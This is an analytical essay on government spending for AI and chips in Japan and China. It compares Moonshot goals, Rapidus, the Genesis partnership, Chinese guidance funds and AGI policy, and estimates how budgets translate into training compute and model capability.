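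Yasuo Kuniyoshi, the new director of the robot goal, set out the second phase in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* (2026). By 2030 one team is to have a robot that can change an adult's nappy, which involves turning, cleaning and dressing a person. Others are working on robots for moving house, farm work and attaching loads to cranes. Kuniyoshi thinks American and Chinese developers rely on huge quantities of simulated or recorded movement. He wants Japanese robots to learn on the spot from little data, with a good sense of touch and bodies that are safe to bump into.

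This is a sensible way to compete with richer rivals, if it works. The project budgets total about ¥13.7 billion, or $90 million, most of it over five years. Figure, an American humanoid maker, raised more than $1 billion in one funding round in 2025. The markets Kuniyoshi has chosen also barely exist. His own survey found no humanoids shipped for homes, care, farming or construction in 2025. In July 2026 the programme's advisory council pointed to the need for extra money, according to the Cabinet Office, which gave no amount.

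### Do the stated reasons hold up?

The government gives three main reasons for the programme: an ageing and shrinking population, natural disasters and climate change. Japan's working-age population did fall, from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million in 2024. The planning papers for the health goal forecast a shortage of 680,000 care workers in 2035 and a 70% chance of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough or under Tokyo within 30 years.

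Whether avatars would help with a labour shortage depends on how many each operator can control, which is why the dropped condition about speed and accuracy mattered. A worker who controls one robot from home still does only one job. But if ten reception desks are each busy for five minutes an hour, one person who can appear at all of them could replace ten receptionists on site. Avatars could also bring in people who can't travel to work, which ATR's *The Ishiguro Project*, from the laboratory of the android designer Hiroshi Ishiguro, gives as a main purpose. The Cabinet Office (2025) says officials plan to count foreign users among those the programme reaches. If they mean people working in Japan from abroad, avatars might supply labour without immigration, a sensitive subject in Japanese politics.

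Disasters are a weaker reason for funding the avatar goal. Norihiro Hagita, who directs it, argued in *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (2023) that extending human abilities would help keep the economy working through disasters and epidemics. Remote work does help with this, but ordinary video calls could provide much of the benefit. The weather goal addresses typhoons far more directly.

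None of this requires raising people's mental abilities "to the top level", and that grand wording makes more sense as a response to rivals and to the timidity of past projects. In the Moonshot programme's founding document, the council recorded complaints that some projects in its predecessor, ImPACT, which started in fiscal 2013, lacked boldness. It added that America, Europe and China were investing on an entirely different scale. Keguan Japan (2020) reported that the new programme aimed to restore Japan as a scientific nation that the world respects.

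So most of the projects were responses to ageing, though prestige and rivalry explain the language used to describe them. A ministry looking for a bold goal could also find experts ready to pursue one, such as Ishiguro, who had been building androids for two decades. Japan's Moonshot programme therefore weakens one assumption behind Goertzel's conjecture, that a government would fund such technology because it was open to the Singularity. Japan's government paid for robot bodies and brain interfaces, though only modestly, without any evident interest in the Singularity.

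Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank and Japan's best-known believer in superintelligence, has predicted AI ten thousand times smarter than people. In 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for the American company OpenAI, about twenty times what the Japanese state had put into those eight Moonshot goals.

### The AI law and Japanese models

Japan's main AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, promotes the technology more than it restricts it. The law created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan. Officials can investigate abuses and advise companies, but the law contains no fines, and businesses have only a duty to cooperate.

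The cabinet adopted the plan in December 2025. It aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and to raise the share of people who use it to 50% and eventually 80%. In a government survey for fiscal 2024, 26.7% of respondents in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Japan could meet the usage targets entirely with American products.

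The industry ministry has a separate policy for building Japanese AI models. Since early 2024 its GENIAC scheme has paid part of the computing costs of selected developers, and in April 2024 the ministry promised five companies up to ¥72.5 billion for AI data centres. In late 2025 the government was planning to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a much larger domestic model. Officials want systems that handle Japanese well and can safely process sensitive industrial data.

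Even some Japanese models are built on foreign ones. ELYZA, which belongs to the telecoms group KDDI, built well-known models on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, much as Yandex did in Russia. Public support for a large domestic model is supposed to reduce this dependence on what foreign companies choose to release.

### Rapidus

Japan's largest investment is in chips. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre-generation chips in Hokkaido. They put in just ¥7.3 billion between them. Japanese factories were then making processors no more advanced than roughly the 40-nanometre generation, so Rapidus licensed IBM's technology and sent engineers to New York to learn it.

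The state has paid for almost everything else. In April 2026 the industry ministry approved another ¥631.5 billion, bringing its research support to about ¥2.35 trillion ($15 billion). The state had also bought ¥100 billion of shares, and it holds a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions. By February 2026 private investors had contributed about ¥175 billion in total, roughly one yen for every fourteen from the state. The government funds the project because companies mostly won't, unlike in American AI, and its veto makes the project close to state-led.

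Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and showed working 2-nanometre transistors that July. It plans mass production in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, so Rapidus will be about two years behind if it keeps to its schedule.

Rapidus has made a working transistor but is still far from running a profitable factory. A processor contains billions of transistors, and Rapidus has to make enough chips without faults to match its rivals' prices. It also needs customers willing to move their designs from TSMC to a company with no track record. The Fifth Generation project ended with working machines and few buyers, and Rapidus could too. The company estimates that it will need more than ¥7 trillion by fiscal 2031, so the state will probably have to pay again.

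Japan also has a safer way than Rapidus to get chips made at home. It promised TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion for two plants in Kumamoto, the first of which began production in late 2024. The plants would keep Japanese carmakers supplied in a crisis over Taiwan, but TSMC would decide what to make there. The case for Rapidus therefore depends on how much Japan values control over production.

### Seventeen sectors and one budget

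Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and named 17 strategic sectors for public and private investment, including AI and chips, quantum computing, fusion, shipbuilding and defence. In AI, the government plans to use the data and know-how of Japanese factories to get AI robots into use early, according to Kuniyoshi. His programme therefore now serves an industrial policy as well as a vision of 2050.

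Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi inherited a 2024 plan to provide more than ¥10 trillion for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion of it is grants and research contracts, and the rest is shares, loan guarantees and other finance that the state might recover. The ¥122.3 trillion budget for fiscal 2026 gives the industry ministry about ¥1.23 trillion for AI and chips, nearly four times the year before, including ¥387.3 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots. Part of the rise is an accounting change, because the government used to fund chips mainly through extra budgets later in the year.

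The allotment equals about 1% of the national budget, the share of US federal spending that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. By that measure, Japan is spending heavily on AI and chips. Most of the money goes to chip manufacturing, which Japan would want even if superintelligence were impossible.

### Joining the American project

On 4 June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) confirms press reports that Japan's share is $500 million of a $1 billion total, but that total covers the Japanese-American partnership, not Genesis as a whole. Each government plans to contribute its $500 million over five years, subject to future budgets. The two sides signed a statement of intent, so the funding has been announced but is not guaranteed.

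Japan's share is about $100 million a year, for a total of ¥78 billion. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing, new materials and laboratories that run themselves. The teams will be able to use the Energy Department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

Japan has its own fund for AI in science, but it was spending very little when the two governments signed. It held ¥32 billion at the end of June and had paid out ¥13 million in the previous three months, according to JST's *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2021 に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高等の公表* (2026).

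| Japanese money | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI and chip framework, to fiscal 2030 | more than ¥10 trillion | Announced, partly guarantees and shares |
| Rapidus, research support to April 2026 | about ¥2.35 trillion | Approved |
| Industry ministry, AI and chips, fiscal 2026 | about ¥1.23 trillion | Budgeted |
| Moonshot, eight of ten goals | about ¥328 billion | Paid into funds |
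| Genesis, over five years | about ¥78 billion | Announced |
| AI in science fund, April to June 2026 | ¥0.013 billion | Spent |

Some of these sums overlap, since the framework covers the industry ministry's spending and much of the support for Rapidus.

Genesis appeals to Japan because Japan can't lead alone. Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020 but is now well behind, and its successor is not due until about 2030. Through Genesis, Japanese scientists can use newer machines now, along with data that no Japanese institute could collect. They also get at least a small say in how AI changes research. Makoto Gonokami, president of RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, wrote in *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership* (2026) that no country could guide AI's development alone.

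Gonokami calls the arrangement a new form of "AI sovereignty", by which he means having enough computers, data and scientific AI of one's own to make independent judgements within a partnership, and offering something the partner can't easily do without. This definition allows a country to be sovereign while relying on someone else's computers, and Gonokami has an interest in it because his institute, RIKEN, will receive some of the money. Still, Japan may not be able to afford complete independence. Segal doubts that middle powers can control every layer of the technology, and notes that many of them hope to be strong in one layer instead.

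The partnership reduces Japan's independence only modestly for now, but the effect could grow. Japanese laboratories would build their methods around American companies' models, which they don't control, and Congress could cut the American half of the funding. Japan would also share valuable laboratory data. Gonokami expects each side to protect its confidential information, but the two governments have yet to show how. The partnership also puts Japan on the American side of a rivalry with China, Japan's largest trading partner. In *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development*, the news agency Jiji Press described one aim as keeping ahead of China.

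Japan doesn't get a frontier model of its own. Access to a partner's computers ends with the partnership, whereas a factory and trained engineers remain. Japan seems to recognize this, since it has approved about thirty times as much money for Rapidus as it has offered to Genesis. But Rapidus uses IBM's process and Dutch lithography machines, and Fugaku's successor will use Nvidia's chips. Even the expensive alternative to relying on allies therefore requires their consent. Japan's best protection is that those allies also need its chip materials and equipment.

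## What has China, left out of the 2012 comparison, done?

In the summer of 2009, Goertzel spent four weeks in China, where he organised a summer school on AGI at Xiamen University. He came away thinking China had a real chance of leading the world in the field. Yet he left China off his 2012 list of major actors.

He had several reasons for optimism. China's economy was growing during a world recession, its universities taught mathematics well, and its students worked long hours. American funders had lost faith in AI after earlier disappointments, whereas Chinese officials treated it like any other technology. The central government often moved slowly, but it could direct enormous resources to a technology once it decided it mattered. He later applied much the same reasoning to Russia.

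He also saw handicaps: China had no large, advanced software industry, its academic disciplines were isolated from one another, junior staff in many workplaces hesitated to contradict their seniors, and government censorship cut researchers off from foreign websites. Goertzel, who was considering moving to China himself, thought foreign AGI experts could make up for much of this. He predicted that if China failed to lead, it would be because it had not recruited enough of them.

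His host in Xiamen, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, already had state money for a project close to the interests of the later Moscow congress. According to *The China Brain Project and the future of industry* (2009), he had 10.5 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and a team of 20 to build China's first "artificial brain" between 2008 and 2011. He planned to build it from tens of thousands of small neural networks. He failed, and the university later dismantled his laboratory, according to a summary of the documentary *Singularity or Bust*.

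In *CCP as a model for AGI*, a 2021 mailing-list discussion, Goertzel replied to someone convinced that China was pursuing AGI with the utmost urgency. He said he had looked "moderately hard" for evidence of this at the top technology companies and universities and had not found it.

He was wrong about the foreign experts, because China's best-known AI laboratories grew mostly by hiring Chinese graduates. Segal estimates that the country now trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back from overseas.

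### A letter to Deng and a defeat at Go

China's state programme is much older than the Singularity movement. In March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then the country's paramount leader. The United States was developing missile defences and Europe had responded with its own research programme, and the scientists warned that China would fall behind for good unless it funded advanced technology too. As with the atomic bomb, specialists had warned a leader of a threat and proposed a response. Deng approved the idea within two days, and the government named it the 863 Programme after the year and month of the letter.

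The 863 Programme included space, biotechnology, robotics and computing. Its work on intelligent computers began as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, but the team soon chose to link ordinary processors together rather than build special logic machines. The team's designs led to Sugon, now a large maker of supercomputers.

China was still far behind the leaders in AI 30 years later. A 2020 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center puts Chinese AI companies before 2016 in the third tier, with German and French ones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most Chinese people had been confident that no machine could master Go, which is far more complex than chess. The paper compares their shock to what Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

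In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set no overall budget, but it aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or 10 trillion including related industries.

According to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), China's AI-related industries were worth more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025. If that figure covers only the core industry, the reading Chinese officials prefer, China met its 2030 target five years early. If it also includes related industries, China reached only about a fifth of the 5 trillion yuan planned for 2025.

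### How a plan turns into money

China's central government sets priorities in a five-year plan. Ministries and provinces then write their own versions, and local officials, whose careers depend partly on meeting the targets, look for projects to support. The current plan (2026–2030) calls for rapid adoption of AI across the economy and leadership in quantum computing and humanoid robots.

Much of the money goes through "guidance funds". A city or ministry puts some money into a fund, persuades banks, state companies and private investors to add more, and buys shares in firms from the favoured industry. By the end of 2022, governments at all levels had set up about 2,100 of these funds, with a combined target of 12.8 trillion yuan (almost $2 trillion). The funds had secured promises for about half of that.

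The largest national funds support chip-making. The government set up the third chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan of registered capital, the sum its shareholders have committed to pay in. The previous two had 343 billion between them. The six biggest state banks promised a third of the new fund's capital. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund for young companies in fields such as AI, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. It hopes to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but its own contribution is reportedly only about 100 billion. The rest would have to come from local governments, state firms and private investors.

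A still larger plan may follow. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. According to the report, as relayed in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), state companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some bank loans and private capital. Officials have not confirmed the plan.

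| Chinese money | Billion yuan | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First two national chip funds, 2014 and 2019 | 343 | Registered capital |
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 | Registered capital |
| National venture fund, over 20 years | 1,000 | Announced, mostly other investors' money |
| Data-centre network, over five years | about 2,000 | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Alibaba and Tencent, July to September 2026 | 132 | Spent |

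If the government goes ahead, the data centres will cost an average of 400 billion yuan a year, or about 0.3% of China's GDP. The Manhattan Project took a slightly larger share of America's GDP in its peak year. The money may also buy more in China than it would in America. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров* attributes China's lower building costs to cheaper labour and components and to concessions from local authorities. Connecting the network with the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. But the network would serve hospitals, transport and city management, so a government could spend that much without anyone trying to build superintelligence.

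"AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through the economy, involves much less central money. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Some cities give small companies vouchers for computing time, and officials press state firms to adopt AI. The Nation Thailand reports that AI adoption in China's major industries already exceeds 80%, but a steelworks with a single AI camera might be counted as an adopter.

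### How much of it reaches AI?

Nobody has a reliable total for the Chinese government's spending on AI. A chip fund pays for factories that also make chips for cars and phones, a guidance fund may announce money it never raises, and the defence budget does not show spending on AI. The central government may also put money into a fund that invests in a provincial fund, so the same money can be counted twice.

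The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues traced individual investments by Chinese government venture funds. These came to about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, and roughly a fifth went to firms working on AI. The figures count money that firms received, so they are better evidence of spending than the size of a fund. But many companies describe themselves as AI firms to attract government investors, and the estimate leaves out research grants, cheap loans and tax breaks.

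Estimates of a single year's spending also disagree. Bank of America analysts forecast that China would spend 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) on AI equipment and buildings in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from government programmes. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) puts all Chinese investment in AI at $139 billion for 2026, a rise of 103%, which implies only about $68 billion in 2025. The two figures may cover different things, but neither the total nor the state's share is known to within a few billion dollars.

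Private spending is easier to follow because Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts. Alibaba, the online shopping company, spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital projects between July and September 2026, up 60% on a year earlier. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Part of the jump came from paying for computing power in advance, so the next quarter may be lower. Together the two companies spent more that quarter than the reported state plan would cost in an average quarter.

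ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs Doubao, China's most popular AI app, does not have to publish accounts. Press reports in late 2025 said it planned to invest about 160 billion yuan in 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and also keeps its finances private. It put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, but this excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

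The Chinese state therefore pays for a much larger share of its country's AI effort than the American government does. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Broadly, the Chinese state pays for chip factories, which private investors find too risky, and may soon pay for a computing network, while companies pay to develop the models.

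This division may not last. Alibaba and Tencent now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for data centres. Its budget had been 380 billion yuan over three years, but The Business Times' *Alibaba’s revenue climbs 9% in testament to China’s AI boom* reports that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, will spend well beyond that. But Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 40% in 2026 by mid-November, and those of two specialist model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had dropped to about a tenth of their peak. Chinese companies still give away many of their models or charge very little for them. If private money runs short, the government will have to decide whether to pay for frontier models itself.

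### What Chinese leaders say

President Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January 2026 and asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove the obstacles holding back Chinese technology. In the same speech, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), he warned provinces against reckless spending. He wanted them to use AI in their existing industries in ways that suited local conditions.

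Xi spoke more broadly in July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. ECNS's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how humans can get along with "thinking machines". He compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and to a powerful horse that needs a rider. He said people must always keep AI under their control, and countries should not use national security as an excuse to restrict it.

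Herald Business' *Xi Jinping attends WAIC for first time* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI "must not become a solo performance by one country" and should be more like a symphony. The day before, China and 28 other countries had signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Like Putin, Xi has an obvious interest in arguing against a monopoly his country does not hold. He also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, which would help spread Chinese technology.

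None of this amounts to a policy on superintelligence. In China, company leaders discuss it most openly. In September 2025 Wu told a conference that AGI was now certain and that Alibaba's ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek also says it aims to build AGI. Senior officials mostly talk about factories, hospitals and public services. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that work on AI should focus strongly on applications.

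### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese government wants. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says the rise of DeepSeek confirms that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, a goal that Chinese companies, institutes and the national government share. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, thinks the Chinese Communist Party has not made its position clear and is mostly interested in particular uses of AI. He also warns that an American crash programme to beat China could provoke China to start its own.

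Part of the dispute is about how to translate one Chinese term. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the leaders may have meant only systems like ChatGPT that can do many jobs. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* lists the term first among the subjects that outsiders misunderstand, and credits Goertzel with popularising "AGI" itself. CSET's view also has support beyond terminology. Beijing's city government has backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and the 2017 plan included research on brain-like intelligence, much as de Garis had proposed in Xiamen.

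China's spending fits the sceptics' view better. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably concentrate chips and researchers in a few places, as the United States did with physicists in the 1940s. China has no known project like that. Its reported data-centre plan would spread computing power around the country, and AI Plus rewards the use of AI rather than invention. The government has also let companies publish some of their best work. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, its first open-weight model from its largest class, and anyone in America can now download it. Officials would be unlikely to allow this if they expected the model's successors to determine who dominates the world.

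CSET argues, reasonably, that building ever larger models may not be the only route to AGI, or even the best one, so China's lack of a giant state laboratory proves little if it is trying other methods. Secrecy makes it even harder to know what China is doing. A country with a network of state data centres could also switch them from serving hospitals to training one very large model faster than another country could build such a network.

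The two sides are partly answering different questions. CSET's evidence shows that many Chinese institutions want to build AGI and that some have government funding. It does not show that the leadership expects AGI soon or would put it ahead of everything else, which is what "racing" usually means in Washington. For now, Chinese policy looks like an attempt to use AI everywhere while staying close enough to the frontier to catch up if someone else makes a breakthrough.

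### A state that paid for decades

China seems to be the best example of what Goertzel imagined for Russia. Its leaders decided in 1986 that advanced technology was a national interest, and their successors kept funding it. Research and development spending rose from about 0.9% of GDP in 2000 to about 2.7% in 2024, while the economy grew many times larger. China's rank changed too. By Segal's count it is now second in AI, well ahead of Europe, and its best open-weight models lead the world, although its strongest systems are still some months behind America's. In 2024 Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

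Belief in the Singularity had little to do with it. The scientists who wrote to Deng feared falling behind, and the leaders who set the 2030 goal had just watched a foreign machine win at Go. This fits Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, though Aum and Wang's study of China suggests that ambition mattered too. China seems to have taken the last three of the four steps in Goertzel's conjecture without relying much on the first.

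It is also hard to say how much of the rise came from state programmes. Companies now do more than three quarters of China's research and development. Alibaba and Tencent paid for their AI with profits from shopping, games and advertising in a market of more than a billion people. The state had also helped them by blocking many of their foreign competitors, but this help appears in no AI budget. Goertzel counted internet censorship among China's handicaps. It did hamper researchers, but it also gave Chinese companies room to grow.

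### Waste and unchosen winners

Some of the money went to people who could not do what they promised. Hongxin Semiconductor, founded in Wuhan in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory, with support from a district government. Its founders had no experience making chips. They hired a former senior TSMC executive and bought an expensive Dutch lithography machine, which they then pledged to a bank as security for a loan. In 2021 the company sent its staff home without having produced a commercial chip.

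Larger ventures also failed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money, defaulted on its debts in 2020, and a court later convicted its former chairman of corruption. Investigators detained several managers of the national chip funds in 2022. After about ten years and several hundred billion yuan, Chinese factories make far better chips than Russian ones do but still cannot match TSMC, partly because of American and allied export controls.

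The same problem has occurred on a smaller scale with data centres. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and inexperienced investors rushed to build them, sometimes in remote places with cheap electricity and few customers. Early in 2025, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of the newest capacity was unused. The authorities have since started to sell the surplus and supervise new projects more closely, but in November 2026 a Party publication was still warning about data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital.

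A failure rate alone does not show that the money was badly spent, because investors in young technology expect most projects to fail. Beraja and colleagues compared government and private venture funds. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose firms that looked weaker at the time, yet those firms grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to follow the government into the same companies. The officials may have found good firms that private investors had overlooked. But firms with an official backer may also win public contracts and cheap loans more easily, in which case their growth would be weaker evidence of the officials' judgement.

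The government has done less well at choosing AI champions. The Belfer Center lists five companies that Xi singled out: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the facial-recognition firm SenseTime. DeepSeek and ByteDance were not on the list. Two of the five, Alibaba and Tencent, are now among the leaders, but officials had assigned Alibaba to develop systems for managing cities and Tencent to work on reading medical scans. Alibaba became a global force in AI with its Qwen models, which were not part of that task. It did so after the government fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its power over online sellers.

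DeepSeek benefited from the state, since Chinese universities trained its researchers, but it did not need to be on a government list. Its parent hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale. In February 2025, a month after one of DeepSeek's models caused American technology shares to fall sharply, Xi Jinping invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with the country's top business leaders.

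## How far can money buy a technological lead?

What a country gets for its money depends on the size of its budget, who will sell to it, and how well its engineers use what they buy. Russia could not buy advanced chips in quantity, while DeepSeek's researchers alarmed American investors by training a model with far less computing power than its rivals used. The link between spending and results is easiest to trace in AI, because the research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of what data centres cost and how capable the resulting models are.

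### From a budget to a model

A government that wants a frontier model has to turn money into chips, power and skilled staff, and then turn those into a trained model. The first equation covers the hardware:

C = (B ÷ p) × s × u × t

B is the budget and p is the price of a chip plus its share of the building, so B ÷ p is the number of chips. Each chip can do s operations per second but in practice achieves only a fraction u of that, and training lasts t seconds. C is the total number of operations, usually called training compute.

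The second equation turns compute into ability:

K = a + b × log₁₀(A × C)

K is a model's score on a broad set of tests, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past results. A is the quality of the algorithms, and it doubles if someone finds a method that needs only half the compute for the same result. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion of chips helps about as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion did.

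Published estimates give rough values for the second equation. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* puts growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. Together, these raise A × C about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI has found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so b is about 13 points.

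A laboratory that doubles its compute and changes nothing else therefore gains roughly what the whole field gains in three months. With ten times the compute, it gains about eleven months of progress. The eight-month estimate could be anything from five to 14 months, so a doubling might gain between two and a half and four months. The rule also understates the effect of money over several years, because researchers use spare chips to test ideas, so a richer laboratory can find better algorithms sooner.

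Individual models show how much the algorithms matter. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier. The two scored about the same, though R1 had an extra stage of training in reasoning, which helps on the tests used. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, beat it with perhaps an eighth of the compute, though both compute figures are speculative.

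### What $10 billion a year would buy

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that xAI became part of. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that the data centre had cost $35.8 billion and had the computing power of 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts use the H100 as a common unit because newer chips are each as powerful as several H100s. Colossus 2 therefore cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

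At that price, a government with $10 billion could buy about 310,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. They would draw about 265 megawatts. Under Epoch AI's operating assumptions, the electricity would cost only about $160 million a year at the average US industrial price.

An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, the first equation gives about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about a hundredth of that, and Grok 4 perhaps a quarter, so the government could train a serious model.

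It would still have a much smaller cluster than the leading companies. The table uses the figures of Epoch AI for late November 2026.

| Data centre | User or owner | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 55% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 52% |
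| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 52% |
| State cluster, first $10 billion | Hypothetical | 310,000 | 21% |

A cluster of 310,000 would have been the world's largest in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's records, so the government's hardware would be about 18 months behind. By the rule above, its model would be only about seven months behind that of a developer with all of Colossus 2 to itself, if the government's staff knew the same algorithms as everyone else. The government would have to spend $20 billion to recover three of those months.

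A steady budget would soon fall behind. If chips become 30% better value each year, three annual payments of $10 billion would buy about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, still fewer than Colossus 2 has today. Meanwhile, the record for the largest site has been doubling every seven months. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects Microsoft to complete a site in Wisconsin in 2028 with almost twice the power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, five times the hypothetical state's annual budget.

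Growth in the leading laboratories' compute will probably slow. According to the same Epoch AI article, once these laboratories use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total industry investment to more than double annually, from a base of about $1 trillion. Few economies could support that for long. With slower growth at the frontier, a follower with a modest but steady budget would lose ground more slowly.

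How the government commits the money also matters. In Epoch AI's cost model, a large American data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, with the price of the servers spread over their working life. A government that could promise $10 billion a year for several years, and borrow against that promise, could therefore pay for about 1,200 megawatts, almost as much as Colossus 2 draws now. The European Union's gigafactory plan lacks this kind of certainty.

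Staff are the best value of the three things on the list. Suppose the government paid a thousand researchers $1 million each, taking the $1 billion from its first year's spending on chips. Its compute would fall by a tenth, which would set progress back by about two weeks. If the government could find a thousand good researchers, they could easily make up that time.

### How large could an American state project get?

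Berg and Ho (2025) did a similar calculation for the United States in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. They concluded that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which would be 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and about two years ahead of the trend.

One estimate assumes that the US government would start a national AI project, pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at the height of Apollo, about $244 billion a year. If four-fifths of that went on hardware for three years, a 100-day training run would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second calculation, based on projected Nvidia sales to American companies, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The estimate's headline figure lies between the two results.

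All those chips in one place would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this would not delay the project, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion. The government could also invoke the Defense Production Act.

They said explicitly that they were not predicting such a project. They took political support for granted and listed several things that could make the estimate wrong. A war over Taiwan might make the government want the project and also cut off its chips. Engineers have to make a series of trial runs before a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten them. Such a large order would also raise the price of chips.

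The money and the chips look more plausible now than they did in July 2025. Four American companies plan to spend about three times $244 billion on capital projects this year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so 27 million is about 14 months of its output. Putting all the chips at a single site looks much less plausible. Colossus 2 draws about 1.2 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to draw about 2.3. A project on this scale would have to spread one training run over several sites, which is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

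Two years of extra compute would also bring only about 14 months of extra capability by the rule above, since algorithms would have improved in those years anyway. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the existing chips, with no new money, would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which is worth about seven months. So about half of the gain would come from taking control of chips that companies already own, which would raise the strongest legal and political objections to a state project.

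### Who has the compute, and how far behind is everyone else?

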